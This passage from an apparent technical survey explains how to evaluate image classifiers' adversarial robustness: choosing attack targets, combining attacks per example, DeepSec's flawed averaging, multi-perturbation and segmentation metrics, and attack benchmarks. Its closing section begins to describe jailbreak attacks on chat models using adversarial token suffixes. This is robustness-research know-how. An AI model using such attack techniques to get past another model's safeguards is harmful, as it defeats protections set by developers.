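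A high logit isn't the same as a nearby decision boundary, however. Suppose that one rival is 2 below the true class and another is 5 below. If moving the image by one unit closes the first gap by 1 and the second by 10, the first boundary is 2 units away and the second only half a unit. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, rank the classes by this estimated distance:

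```
distance to class t ≈ (z_y - z_t) / ||∇z_t - ∇z_y||
```

For a linear classifier and Euclidean distance, this finds the closest wrong class exactly. Under an l-infinity bound, the denominator is instead the sum of the absolute values of the entries of the gradient difference. DeepFool and untargeted FAB make a similar estimate at every step. That requires a gradient for every class, so Croce and Hein didn't run untargeted FAB on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. MALT makes the estimate only once, on the original image, for the 100 classes with the highest logits. It then runs APGD towards the nine that seem closest.

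Melamed and colleagues compared MALT with AutoAttack, which takes its nine targets from the highest logits. MALT broke every image that AutoAttack broke and a few more. In two of the new cases, the successful target class ranked 18th and 52nd by logit, respectively. Robust accuracy was 0.02 to 0.06 points lower under MALT than under AutoAttack on five ImageNet models, and 0 to 0.07 points lower on four CIFAR-100 models. Estimating the distance for all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of 100 did not change the result on the one model they tried.

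MALT was also about five times faster than AutoAttack on ImageNet, mostly because it leaves out two of AutoAttack's attacks, not because it chooses better targets. Melamed and colleagues count up to 9,727 forward and backward passes through the network per image for AutoAttack and 1,900 for MALT. AutoAttack's targeted APGD takes only 1,800 of its passes, and the two attacks that MALT omits take most of the rest. On these models, nine targets chosen by logit would probably have done almost as well with the same amount of computation.

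### Choosing the target during the attack

An attack can also choose its target based on its first few steps. Tariolle and Yger tested this in *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) on attacks that have access to the model's class probabilities but not its gradients. Their method starts untargeted, switches to targeting the wrong class with the highest probability, and keeps that target until the attack succeeds or runs out of queries.

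The main comparison of losses used Square Attack on an ordinary ImageNet network, with ε = 8/255 and up to 15,000 queries. Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that improve its loss.

| Loss | Success, untargeted | Success, target fixed early |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 85.0% | 98.0% |
| Margin | 98.7% | 98.7% |

Untargeted cross-entropy only rewards a lower probability for the true class. One patch may raise one wrong class and the next patch another, so the attack can use many queries without bringing any single class close to winning. With a fixed target, the patches are all chosen to raise the same class. The margin loss already compares the true class with its strongest rival at every step, so a fixed target adds little. The margin attack's success rate is weak evidence of this because it had at most 1.3 points left to gain, but fixing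 a target didn't make the attack faster either. It took 1,583 queries on average with a target and 1,453 without.

A targeted attack's success depends on the choice of target. With a random target, Square Attack with cross-entropy loss succeeded only 53% of the time, far less often than the untargeted attack. Starting with the class ranked second on the original image as the target raised success to 96%. Waiting for the leading wrong class to settle and then switching to it worked equally well, and the timing of the switch didn't matter anywhere from 5 to 500 steps.

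Fixing one target therefore helps by keeping the search in a consistent direction, and a margin loss can do the same. The multi-targeted attack has the further advantage of trying classes that an attack using a margin loss would never target. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives a related reason to run both targeted and untargeted attacks. Many untargeted attacks lower the model's confidence in the right answer, while targeted ones raise its confidence in a wrong one, and these aren't exact opposites.

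The second advantage seems to matter more on robust models. Tariolle and Yger found no significant gain from fixing one target on two adversarially trained ImageNet networks, where the attack on most images either succeeded within 100 steps or never did. Even targeting the class that the untargeted attack eventually reached did not help. They used only 50 images and no gradients, so they could have missed a small gain. On Croce and Hein's adversarially trained ImageNet network, trying nine targets with a gradient-based attack lowered robust accuracy by 4.3 points.

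## Combining attacks by the worst case for each example

No single loss, step size, starting point or choice of targets works best on every model, so careful evaluators run several attacks and combine the results into one number. They usually take the worst case for each example, counting an image as robust only if every restart of every attack fails on it.

Let r(a, i) be 1 if the model still classifies image i correctly after attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. For n images,

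```
per-example worst case = (1/n) · Σ_i min_a r(a, i)
```

On each image, the minimum over attacks is no larger than r(a, i) for any single attack a, so the average of these minimums over images can't exceed the robust accuracy under the best single attack. This average is still an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

Suppose an evaluator runs three attacks on ten images, all of which the model classifies correctly when unaltered.

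| | Images broken | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| Attack B | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |
| Attack C | 7 | 90% |
| Average of the three scores | | 70% |
| Per-example worst case | 1 to 7 | 30% |

The 30% can't be worked out from the three scores alone. Attacks that break four, four and one images could together break anywhere from four to nine, so the combined figure could be anywhere from 10% to 60%. The evaluator needs to know which images each attack broke under the same perturbation bound. Published results often don't provide this. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) notes that some papers report success rates at a fixed bound and others report the median size of the perturbation.

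In *New CleverHans Feature*, Ian Goodfellow calls the rule attack bundling and gives an extreme case in which each of n attacks breaks a different one of n images. With 100 images, each attack alone leaves 99% robust accuracy, but taking the worst case for each image leaves zero. Real attacks overlap far more. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends per-example scoring but says that the best single attack often gives a very close result.

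This method takes the worst case over attacks for each image, then averages the results over the test set. As *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out, a figure of 90% gives no information about the images that are easiest to attack. Some of them might be misclassified after a much smaller change than the bound allows.

### Averages and the DeepSec case

If the evaluator adds two useless attacks to the ten-image example, the average rises from 70% to 82%. The model hasn't changed, and the per-example worst case is still 30%. An evaluator can therefore raise the average by adding weak attacks or by implementing the existing ones badly.

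In 2019, Ling and colleagues presented DeepSec, a software platform for comparing attacks and defenses, at a security conference. It scored each defense by its average over many attacks. NAT, an early form of adversarial training, had the highest average on CIFAR-10, and Ling and colleagues described all the defenses as "more or less" effective.

According to Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, a DeepSec score of 60% would mean that a randomly chosen attack fails 60% of the time. The attacker first picks a distance, choosing l-infinity 50% of the time, l2 45% of the time, and l0, which counts the changed values, 5% of the time. The attacker then picks a random attack for that distance. No real attacker would choose attacks this way. Carlini also noted that NAT had been less robust to earlier attacks than the Mądry group's method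 under every distance.

Taking the worst case instead of the average wouldn't have fixed DeepSec's evaluation, because the individual results were also unreliable. DeepSec made its adversarial examples on an undefended model and replayed them on the defended ones, so it measured how well attacks transfer between models. Its fast gradient sign attack succeeded on 30.4% of MNIST images, while Carlini's version succeeded on 66% against the same model. DeepSec also trained the Mądry group's defense on a smaller network and for 20 epochs instead of the 83 the method calls for. Averaging was only one of several possible reasons for the wrong ranking.

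Success rates can mislead when attacks are scored on different images. DeepSec tested defenses only on adversarial examples that had fooled the undefended model, so the number of images varied by attack. Against one defense, a one-step attack had a 39% success rate on 134 images, or about 52 successes. Its iterative version had a 16.3% success rate on 1,000 images, or 163 successes. The weaker one-step attack therefore looked more than twice as strong. Per-example scoring avoids this only if every attack starts from the same images.

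### Why different attacks add more than similar ones

An attack's value to a combination depends on how many images it breaks that the others miss. In the ten-image example, attack C is weak but lowers the combined robust accuracy from 40% to 30%. A fourth attack that broke images 1 to 5 would be the strongest single attack but would not lower the combined accuracy further, because the other attacks already break those images.

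Goodfellow combined three similar attacks on an MNIST model: PGD with 40 steps, PGD with 1,000 steps, and uniform noise. The combination was only slightly stronger than the 1,000-step attack alone.

Croce and Hein chose the four parts of AutoAttack to fail in different ways:

- APGD on the cross-entropy, untargeted, with one run of 100 steps.
- APGD on the targeted DLR loss, with 100 steps towards each of nine classes.
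- Targeted FAB, the smallest-change attack, also with nine classes.
- Square Attack, the gradient-free random search, with 5,000 queries.

The table shows robust accuracy under each part and under the per-example worst case.

| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
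| Bilateral training, CIFAR-10 | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Mądry, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

Combining the four attacks mainly protects against relying on one that works poorly on the model being tested. On k-winners-take-all, FAB doesn't break a single image, and the gradient-free attack does best. On bilateral training, the ranking is nearly reversed. An evaluator who doesn't know in advance which kind of model they are testing can get a reasonable answer by running all four. Averaging the four scores on k-winners-take-all would have given 43%.

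Combining attacks usually gains little from the fact that different attacks break different images. On 41 of the 46 models in Croce and Hein's main comparison, the four attacks together lowered measured accuracy by at most 0.65 points more than the best single attack. On the other five, the difference was between 1.1 and 2.2 points. Those five are a k-winners-take-all network, two networks from bilateral training, and one each from adversarial interpolation and sensible training, all defenses on which ordinary attacks work poorly. A large gap between the best single attack and the combination is probably a sign that none of the attacks is working well.

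A varied set of attacks can still overestimate robustness if the most effective one runs too briefly. Against k-winners-take-all, the four attacks in AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy to 18.50% at their normal settings. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack twice as many queries and ten restarts, it alone lowered robust accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images.

### Passing on only the survivors

Once an attack has broken an image, further attacks on it can't change the score. The evaluator can therefore run the attacks in sequence and give each one only the images that no earlier attack has broken. AutoAttack's public code does this.

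The Mądry CIFAR-10 model classifies 8,714 of 10,000 unaltered images correctly, and it still classifies 4,475 of them correctly after APGD on the cross-entropy. The other attacks in AutoAttack need to run only on those 4,475 images, and they reduce the number to 4,404.

| Attack | Steps or queries per image | Images, no cascade | Images, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 8,714 | 8,714 |
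| APGD, targeted DLR | 900 | 8,714 | 4,475 |
| FAB | 900 | 8,714 | about 4,420 |
| Square | 5,000 | 8,714 | about 4,410 |

If every attack uses its whole budget on each image it receives, the cascade reduces the total from about 60 million steps and queries to 31 million. This count is rough because a query takes less work than a gradient step. With Square Attack first, the cascade would need about 52 million. For deterministic attacks, the order affects the amount of computation but not the score, so it makes sense to start with the attack that breaks the most images per unit of computation. The cascade saves the most computation on weak models, where few images reach the later attacks, and the least on very robust ones.

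The cascade loses some information. If Square Attack runs last and breaks 15 images, the evaluator can't tell whether it would have broken 15 or 4,000 on its own. That number matters because a gradient-free attack that breaks more images than PGD is a sign of gradient masking. Running each attack separately on a few hundred images would recover most of that information.

An attack's stopping rule should match its goal. Some models refuse to answer when their confidence is below a threshold, so an attack on them has to cause a confident error. Goodfellow recommends continuing to attack each image until the model's confidence in the wrong answer passes the threshold.

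### Several kinds of perturbation

AutoAttack's four parts all search the same allowed set, so they all estimate the same robust accuracy, and an average of their scores has no useful meaning. But when an evaluator tests a model against l-infinity changes, l1 changes and small rotations, the model has a separate true robust accuracy for each, and the evaluator can reasonably combine them in more than one way.

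Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define two criteria. Let S₁ to Sₙ be the allowed sets and R(S) the error rate when the attacker may use any change in S:

```
average criterion = (1/n) · Σ_i R(S_i)
maximum criterion = R(S_1 ∪ S_2 ∪ ... ∪ S_n)
```

Under the maximum criterion, the attacker picks the most damaging kind of change for each image, which is the per-example rule. Tramèr and Boneh consider it the better criterion for security, while the average shows more clearly how robustness to one kind of change trades off against robustness to another. The table gives their results as accuracies on 1,000 test images.

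| Dataset and changes tested | Changes used in training | Average | Per-example worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: l-infinity, l1, l2 | l2 | 46.7% | 0.4% |
| MNIST: l-infinity, l1, l2 | l-infinity | 38.2% | 6.8% |
| CIFAR-10: l-infinity, l1 | l-infinity | 44.9% | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-10: l-infinity, l1 | l1 | 60.0% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10: l-infinity, l1 | both, worst for each image | 64.1% | 61.1% |

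The MNIST model trained on l2 changes looks moderately robust on average but has almost no robustness against an attacker who can choose the kind of change for each image. In the last row, the average and worst-case figures are close because most images are robust either to both kinds of change or to neither.

Some of the trade-off may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh analyze a two-class problem from earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues, in which one input value usually equals the label, 1 or −1, and many others are each weakly correlated with it. An l1 attacker can use its whole budget to reverse the one reliable value, and an l-infinity attacker can shift all the weakly correlated values slightly. They prove that if the bounds are large enough for both attacks, no classifier can have an average error across the two below one half, the error rate of guessing.

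Even the maximum criterion can overestimate robustness, because an attacker might mix kinds of change on the same image. Tramèr and Boneh combined rotations with l-infinity noise, each at half strength and in other proportions. Compared with making the attacker choose one kind, allowing mixing lowered robust accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing l-infinity and l1 changes on CIFAR-10 lowered it by only 3.1 points. They prove that for a linear two-class model, mixing two such distance-bounded changes does not help the attacker more than using one.

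Running a separate attack for each kind of change also ignores the others during the search. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, merge them into one attack, called multi steepest descent. From the current point, it tries one step suited to each distance, projects each result into the allowed set for that distance, and keeps the one with the highest loss:

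```
for each distance p:
    candidate[p] = project_p( δ + step_p )
δ = the candidate with the highest loss
```

The attack can take an l1 step at one iteration and an l-infinity step at the next, but it always ends inside one of the allowed sets. Maini and colleagues used it for adversarial training, and compared this with training on the examples from all the separate attacks and with training on only the worst of those examples for each input.

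| Training method, CIFAR-10 | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Per-example worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of the separate attacks | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| All separate attacks | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Merged attack | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

The last two models differ by only 1.3 points in their average over the three distances but by 6.4 points in the worst case. For testing, Maini and colleagues added many other attacks, including gradient-free ones. On MNIST, nearly all the models from their search over training settings kept more than 50% robust accuracy until the set of attacks included a gradient-free one.

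*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 CIFAR-10 models on 180 attacks, covering nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. Some of these attacks are so strong that no model could be expected to withstand them, so every model's worst-case accuracy would be near zero. The benchmark therefore divides each model's accuracy under an attack by the accuracy of a small network trained against that attack, and multiplies by 100. The best average score was 67.76, but the best worst-case score was 3.30.

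A score of 3.30 means that the model's accuracy under its worst attack is at most 3.3%, while random guessing gives 10% on CIFAR-10. In 2023 every model on the leaderboard scored below random guessing on this measure, although average robustness had improved. Dai and colleagues also found that extra training data raised the average score but hardly changed the worst-case score.

Their worst case is the single attack that does the most damage over the whole test set. Taking the worst of all 180 attacks for each example could only lower the scores. But none of the 16 models had trained on every kind of attack in the test, so the low scores show how poorly robustness carries over to unfamiliar changes, but not how well a model could do if its developers knew all nine kinds in advance.

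### Scores that don't average over images

The per-example rule works because robust accuracy is an average in which each image counts separately. In semantic segmentation, a model assigns a class to every pixel, and an attack tries to change as many of these labels as possible. For pixel accuracy, the evaluator can still pick the most damaging attack on each image. The rule needs more care with the more common score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), because mIoU isn't an average in which each image counts separately.

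For each class, the intersection is the number of pixels that the model correctly assigns to that class, and the union is the number that belong to the class, that the model assigns to it, or both. Researchers usually sum each count over the whole test set, divide the total intersection by the total union, and then average the results over the classes.

Suppose a test set has two images and we measure only the class "bird". The first image contains a bird of 10 pixels. Attack A makes the model miss all 10, while attack B leaves them correctly labeled but makes the model label 90 other pixels as bird. On the second image, the intersection is 50 pixels and the union is 100 under either attack.

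| Attack on the first image | Score on that image | Score on both images |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0/10 = 0% | 50/110 = 45% |
| B | 10/100 = 10% | 60/200 = 30% |

Attack A does more damage to the first image, but attack B does more damage to the total. The best attack for one image depends on which attacks are chosen for all the others, and with three attacks and 1,000 images there are 3¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

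Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, use a greedy search to choose an attack for each image. They start by using the attack that gives the lowest mIoU on the test set for every image. Then they go through the images in random order, switching an image to another attack whenever that lowers the overall mIoU, and repeat until a full round produces no further decrease. This usually takes five to ten rounds and very little computation, because the pixel counts are already known. The search never does worse than the best single attack, but it can miss the best combination.

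On one of Croce and colleagues' robust models, with ε at 8/255, the lowest mIoU under any single attack was 38.4%, and combining their three attacks lowered it to 34.6%. The combination also lowered pixel accuracy from 73.9% to 71.7%. These drops are larger than those on most image classifiers, probably because two of the attacks target pixel accuracy and the third targets mIoU. All three attacks need gradients, so Croce and colleagues warn that the combination may overestimate the robustness of models with gradient masking.

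Another option is to compute the overlap for each image and average over images, so that the simple rule applies again. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) ran ten attacks on every image and reported both scores. On one of Croce and colleagues' models, the usual mIoU was about 33% under attack and the image-wise version about 13%. The attacks often made the model miss small objects, which count for little in the usual score, while it still found large ones. The choice of score here changed the result more than the choice of attack usually does.

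Halmosi and colleagues picked the attack with the lowest overlap on each image for the usual mIoU too. As the bird example shows, this doesn't always give the lowest overall score, so a greedy search might have lowered their figures further.

### Randomized models

Like restarts, combining attacks can lower a randomized model's measured accuracy by luck alone. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 5% of the time on every image, whatever the attacker does. With one try per image, measured robust accuracy is 95%. With 20 tries, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so robust accuracy under the per-example rule falls to 36%.

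The remedy for a randomized model is to choose the attack on each example by how often it succeeds, then measure robust accuracy separately. Croce and Hein ran the model five times on each attack's result, kept the altered image that it misclassified most often, and then computed robust accuracy on the kept images. They left out FAB because its results lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can make the model classify them correctly again.

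The final measurement should use new runs of the model. In the example, if an evaluator compares four attacks over five runs each and reports the highest error rate from those same runs, the reported rate averages about 15% instead of 5%. Rerunning the selected attack would give an average of 5%.

Whether a lucky success should count also depends on the threat model. An attacker who has one chance to get past a face scanner needs an image that works reliably, but one who can submit the same image 20 times, or sample 20 replies from a language model, needs only one success, so 36% is the right figure for the example above. In that case, the evaluator should fix the number of tries in advance and use the same number for every model.

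## Experiments that vary several choices at once

Some larger experiments vary several attack choices together. The effect of the step size may depend on the loss, so testing one choice at a time doesn't show which matters most. Running several attacks protects an evaluator from one badly chosen loss or step size, but it doesn't show this either.

### Losses crossed with step sizes

In 2020, Croce and Hein tested every combination of three losses and seven step rules on 43 models trained to resist l-infinity attacks. The step rules were plain PGD with three fixed step sizes, PGD with momentum at the same three sizes, and APGD. Every attack had five restarts of 100 iterations. Among the fixed-step attacks, PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4 most often gave the lowest robust accuracy. The table compares its average robust accuracy over the 43 models with APGD's.

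| Step rule | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed step | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy with another loss lowers average measured robustness by 4.4 to 5.5 points, while replacing the fixed step size with APGD lowers it by 0.8 to 1.9 points. On average, changing the loss has several times the effect of changing the step-size schedule.

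A few models produce most of this difference, however. With the fixed step, four of the 43 account for 82% of the gain from switching to the margin loss. They are the Atzmon network, two versions of a 2020 defense by Pang and colleagues, and an MNIST model by Taghanaki and colleagues. Switching the loss lowers robust accuracy on one of the Pang models from 85.72% to 0.53%. On the median model, the two losses differ by only 0.9 points, and cross-entropy is stronger on 17 models. APGD's median gain with cross-entropy is about 0.25 points.

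Croce and Hein also compared APGD with the best of the six fixed-step attacks on each model. APGD did better on 32 of the 43 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. This comparison is demanding because finding the best of six attacks takes six times the computation of running one. APGD did worse mainly on models where steps of 2ε worked best.

The margin loss did 21 points worse than DLR on a network from bilateral training. The best margin attack left the network with 56.71% robust accuracy, and the best DLR attack left it with 35.15%. Results for a second network trained with the same method show how strongly the choices can interact. All the attacks in this table are plain PGD.

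| Loss | Steps of ε/10 | Steps of ε/4 | Steps of 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 61.92% | 60.61% | 54.96% |
| Margin | 59.93% | 58.42% | 52.56% |
| DLR | 61.40% | 53.79% | 38.23% |

When the baseline attack uses cross-entropy loss and steps of ε/10, changing only the loss to DLR lowers robust accuracy by 0.5 points, and changing only the step size to 2ε lowers it by 7. Changing both lowers it by almost 24. An evaluator who compared the losses only at ε/10, the smallest step size, would conclude that the loss hardly matters.

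The best step size can also differ between losses. On the Atzmon network, increasing the step size from ε/10 to 2ε lowers robust accuracy from 57.45% to 44.62% with the DLR loss but raises it from 40.37% to 42.30% with the margin loss. With cross-entropy, robust accuracy stays at 78.94% because rounding has removed most of the gradient and no step size can restore it.

Such effects are much smaller on models trained with ordinary adversarial training. On the Mądry CIFAR-10 model, all 21 combinations give a robust accuracy between 44.56% and 48.13%. Croce and Hein also found only marginal differences between the losses on models trained against l2 attacks.

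### Attacks built from interchangeable parts

Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, varied more choices. They took eight known attacks apart and recombined the pieces:

- four losses, one of which is simply the true class's logit
- three ways of reweighting the gradient, including none
- three distances, which determine the shape of each step
- four optimizers
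- a random start or none
- a change of variables that keeps pixel values valid without clipping, or none

This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, of which 568 were new. The attacks were tested on both ordinary and adversarially trained models, using seven datasets, three of images and four of features from network traffic, websites and computer memory.

The threat models add the size of the change, measured as l0, l2 or l-infinity distance, to θ times the attack's computing time in seconds, with θ between 0 and 2. Sheatsley and colleagues take the lowest accuracy that any of the 576 attacks reached at each total as a reference, which they call the Pareto Ensemble Attack. They rank the attacks by the area between each one's accuracy curve and the reference. No single attack matched the reference at every total.

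To find out which parts of an attack mattered, they compared pairs of options under particular conditions, such as two optimizers on MNIST. Of 1,690 comparisons on ordinary models, 1,536 were statistically significant. The change of variables lost all 86 of its significant comparisons. Of the 503 comparisons that involved optimizers, Adam won half, plain gradient steps won 33%, and APGD's optimizer won 16%. Among losses, the true class's logit won 47% of 472 comparisons and cross-entropy won 34%.

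These counts show how often an option won but not by how much, and they depend on the model. On CIFAR-10, attacks with cross-entropy beat otherwise identical attacks with DLR about 51% of the time on the ordinary model and 96% of the time on the adversarially trained one. Sheatsley and colleagues trained their robust models with ordinary PGD, and they suggest that cross-entropy works well on these models because training used the same loss. In Croce and Hein's results for the Mądry CIFAR-10 model, the best attack also used cross-entropy, and the best DLR attack was about 1.5 points weaker. DLR did much better than cross-entropy in Croce and Hein's averages because of its results on unusual defenses.

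A random start was better in 51 of 83 comparisons, but this is little evidence about the effect of restarts, because each attack used only one start. Under l0, a random start can use up most of the allowed change before the search begins.

The ranking of attacks changed greatly between ordinary and robust models. On MNIST, with l2 distance and no penalty for time, the ten best attacks on the ordinary model had a median rank of 445th out of 576 on the adversarially trained one. Yet only 334 of the 1,690 comparisons between individual options shifted by ten percentage points or more. Apparently, a few components whose value depends on the model are enough to change the ranking of whole attacks, so an attack tuned on an undefended network may be a poor choice for testing a defense.

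### Equal budgets and different code

Two attacks with the same number of iterations can need very different amounts of computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) therefore limited every attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and the original authors' code, on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models.

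Their measure, optimality, uses the curve of robust accuracy against the perturbation bound. For each image, they take the smallest successful change that any attack found, and build the best known curve from these. An attack's score is

```
optimality = (B - area under the attack's curve)
           / (B - area under the best known curve)
```

where B is the model's ordinary accuracy times the bound at which the best curve reaches zero. If B is 9 and the areas are 4 for the attack and 3 for the best curve, the optimality is 5/6, or 83%. An attack that always finds the smallest known change scores 100%. The table shows the winner for each distance, averaged over the models.

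| Distance | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| l1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 98.0% |
| l2 | DDN, 92.9% | DDN, 98.6% |
| l-infinity | Targeted APGD, 97.6% | Targeted APGD, 99.2% |

σ-zero, PDPGD and DDN search for the smallest change that causes an error. APGD needs a fixed bound, so Cinà and colleagues added a search over bounds, which counts towards its 2,000 passes.

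For l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, untargeted APGD scored 97.5% and the best implementation of PGD scored 93.2%. Implementations of the same attack sometimes differed far more. For l1 attacks on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code scored 90.9% and the ART library's version scored about 26%. ART's version used five random starts by default instead of one, so it ran out of passes before it could try small bounds.

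On ImageNet under l-infinity, APGD scored 97.0% in the AdvLib library and 39.1% in the original code. Cinà and colleagues note that AdvLib used the DLR loss by default, while the original code used cross-entropy. The loss probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since it changed APGD's results only slightly on Croce and Hein's adversarially trained ImageNet network, which kept 30.9% robust accuracy with cross-entropy and 32.0% with DLR.

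Nearly all of the highest-ranked attacks normalize the gradient, and none of the winners uses a fixed step size. Only a few of the highest-ranked attacks use Adam or momentum. But these attacks differ in many ways, so the ranking shows the effect of any one part less clearly than Sheatsley and colleagues' recombinations do.

No attack in the benchmark scored 100%, which suggests that combining attacks could help. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to divide a fixed number of passes among attacks, restarts and target classes. The algorithm starts with no runs and repeatedly adds or extends whichever run most improves average optimality per extra pass. They chose the combinations on 17 defenses and tested them on 13 others.

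With 12,000 passes under l-infinity, the algorithm gave 8,700 to restarts and only 100 to targeted runs. Under l2, it gave 4,000 to restarts and 4,700 to targeted runs. The l-infinity result is surprising because Croce and Hein found targeted attacks stronger on almost every CIFAR-10 model. The results may differ because Scionis and colleagues scored the whole curve, whereas Croce and Hein measured robust accuracy at a single bound.

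AutoAttack was already close to the best known curve under l-infinity. Its optimality on the 13 test defenses was between 98.3% and 99.7%, compared with 99.1% to 99.9% for the new combination. So for recent adversarially trained models under the usual l-infinity threat model, choosing better among known attacks seems to offer little further gain. The gap was larger under l2, where AutoAttack's lowest score was 93.7% and the new combination's was 98.4%.

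### Whether the ranking of defenses changes

Croce and Hein's results for 25 CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255 show how much a weak attack can change the ranking of defenses. The ranking under APGD with cross-entropy has a correlation of only 0.17 with the ranking under AutoAttack, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The model ranked first under the cross-entropy attack, with 89.48% accuracy, is last under AutoAttack, with 0.00%. The models ranked second, third and fourth under the cross-entropy attack are 17th, 22nd and 16th under AutoAttack.

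On 16 of the 25 models, the cross-entropy attack gave scores within five points of AutoAttack's. The two rankings of these 16 models differ only by two swaps between neighbours, whose AutoAttack scores are less than one point apart. Much of the disagreement between the full rankings therefore comes from the other nine models.

The attack seems to have little effect even on which images a robust model gets wrong. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) ranked 500 validation images by how often they were still classified correctly under attack. On healthy adversarially trained models, 20-step PGD with five restarts gave almost the same ranking as AutoAttack (agreement of 0.984 out of 1). The pattern of difficult images changed sharply only in a model whose training had collapsed and in one with altered logits.

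An attack can rank defenses correctly and still overstate their robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) tests a fast form of adversarial training that uses one-step attacks. On CIFAR-10, its model had 51.31% robust accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. The closest competing method scored 41.65% under AutoAttack, so changing the attack moved the score more than ten times as much as changing the training method. Comparing one method's PGD score with the other's AutoAttack score would therefore not show which method is more robust.

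Rankings are much less stable for models without adversarial training. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* tests 42 pretrained image encoders, which turn images into features for other systems to use, with a linear classifier added to each. With an l2 bound of 0.25, one encoder, ViT-B/16, kept 60.1% of its correct answers under 10-step PGD but only 8.4% under 200 steps. Another, DINO ViT-S/16, lost just 2 points. Across all 42, accuracy under the 10-step attack had a rank correlation of −0.006 with the further loss under 200 steps, so it did not predict which encoders would lose the most. In the same study, extra restarts barely changed the ranking of 20 encoders, so checking restarts alone would have missed this problem.

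The short attack does contain a useful warning, which the study calls drift. The margin is the true class's lead over the class that was its closest rival on the original image. Drift is how much further PGD lowers the margin than a single step does, divided by the fall that a linear approximation predicts for that step. If the margin starts at 6, the predicted fall is 4, one step lowers the margin by 3, and ten steps lower it by 5, then the drift is (5 − 3)/4 = 0.5. The model is still correct after ten steps, with a margin of 1, but the extra steps lowered the margin a lot, and more steps may lower it further.

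An encoder's median drift had a rank correlation of 0.811 with its later loss of accuracy. Seventeen encoders lost at least 20 points of accuracy between 10 and 200 steps. If an evaluator ran the long attack on only the 11 encoders with the highest drift, they would find 11 of these 17. Choosing 11 encoders by accuracy under the short attack would find 5, about as many as choosing at random. The attacks took 2.15 GPU-hours with 10 steps and 41.03 with 200, so choosing by drift could save a lot of computation.

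The study also tested four adversarially trained encoders, and none lost any accuracy when the attack went from 10 to 200 steps. This fits the small differences on robust models elsewhere, but the test was easy because the attack could change each image by only 0.25 in l2 norm. Evaluators usually allow 3 on ImageNet, and a longer attack might matter more at that limit.

A stronger attack doesn't always give a more useful ranking. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers on many criteria, uses one-step attacks and PGD because AutoAttack reduced nearly every model without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy, which made them hard to tell apart. But two training setups appeared to improve robustness under the weaker attacks and made no difference under AutoAttack. The apparent improvements weren't statistically significant, and the models may only have been harder to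 attack with a simple method.

Some changes in ranking come from changing the threat model, and a better attack wouldn't remove them. Scionis and colleagues found that varying the l2 bound moved 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defenses by at least five places. In *RobustBlack* (2024), the ImageNet defense that did best against AutoAttack did worse than the other leading defenses against attackers who couldn't see the model. That defense combines an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one, and attackers who can't see the model often prepare their images on an ordinary network. The defense can still be the most robust of the group against an attacker with full access, but someone concerned mainly about attackers without access might reasonably choose another.

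## What attacks on language models optimize

An attack on a chat model is usually meant to make it answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers call a successful attempt a jailbreak and report the attack success rate, here the share of requests on which the attack works. A badly designed attack lowers this rate and makes the model look safer than it is.

Text consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so an attacker can't change it by small amounts as they can a pixel value. The attacker usually has no perturbation bound either, and may add a block of extra tokens to the request, often a meaningless suffix of limited length. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so even a ten-token suffix has about 10⁵¹ possible values.

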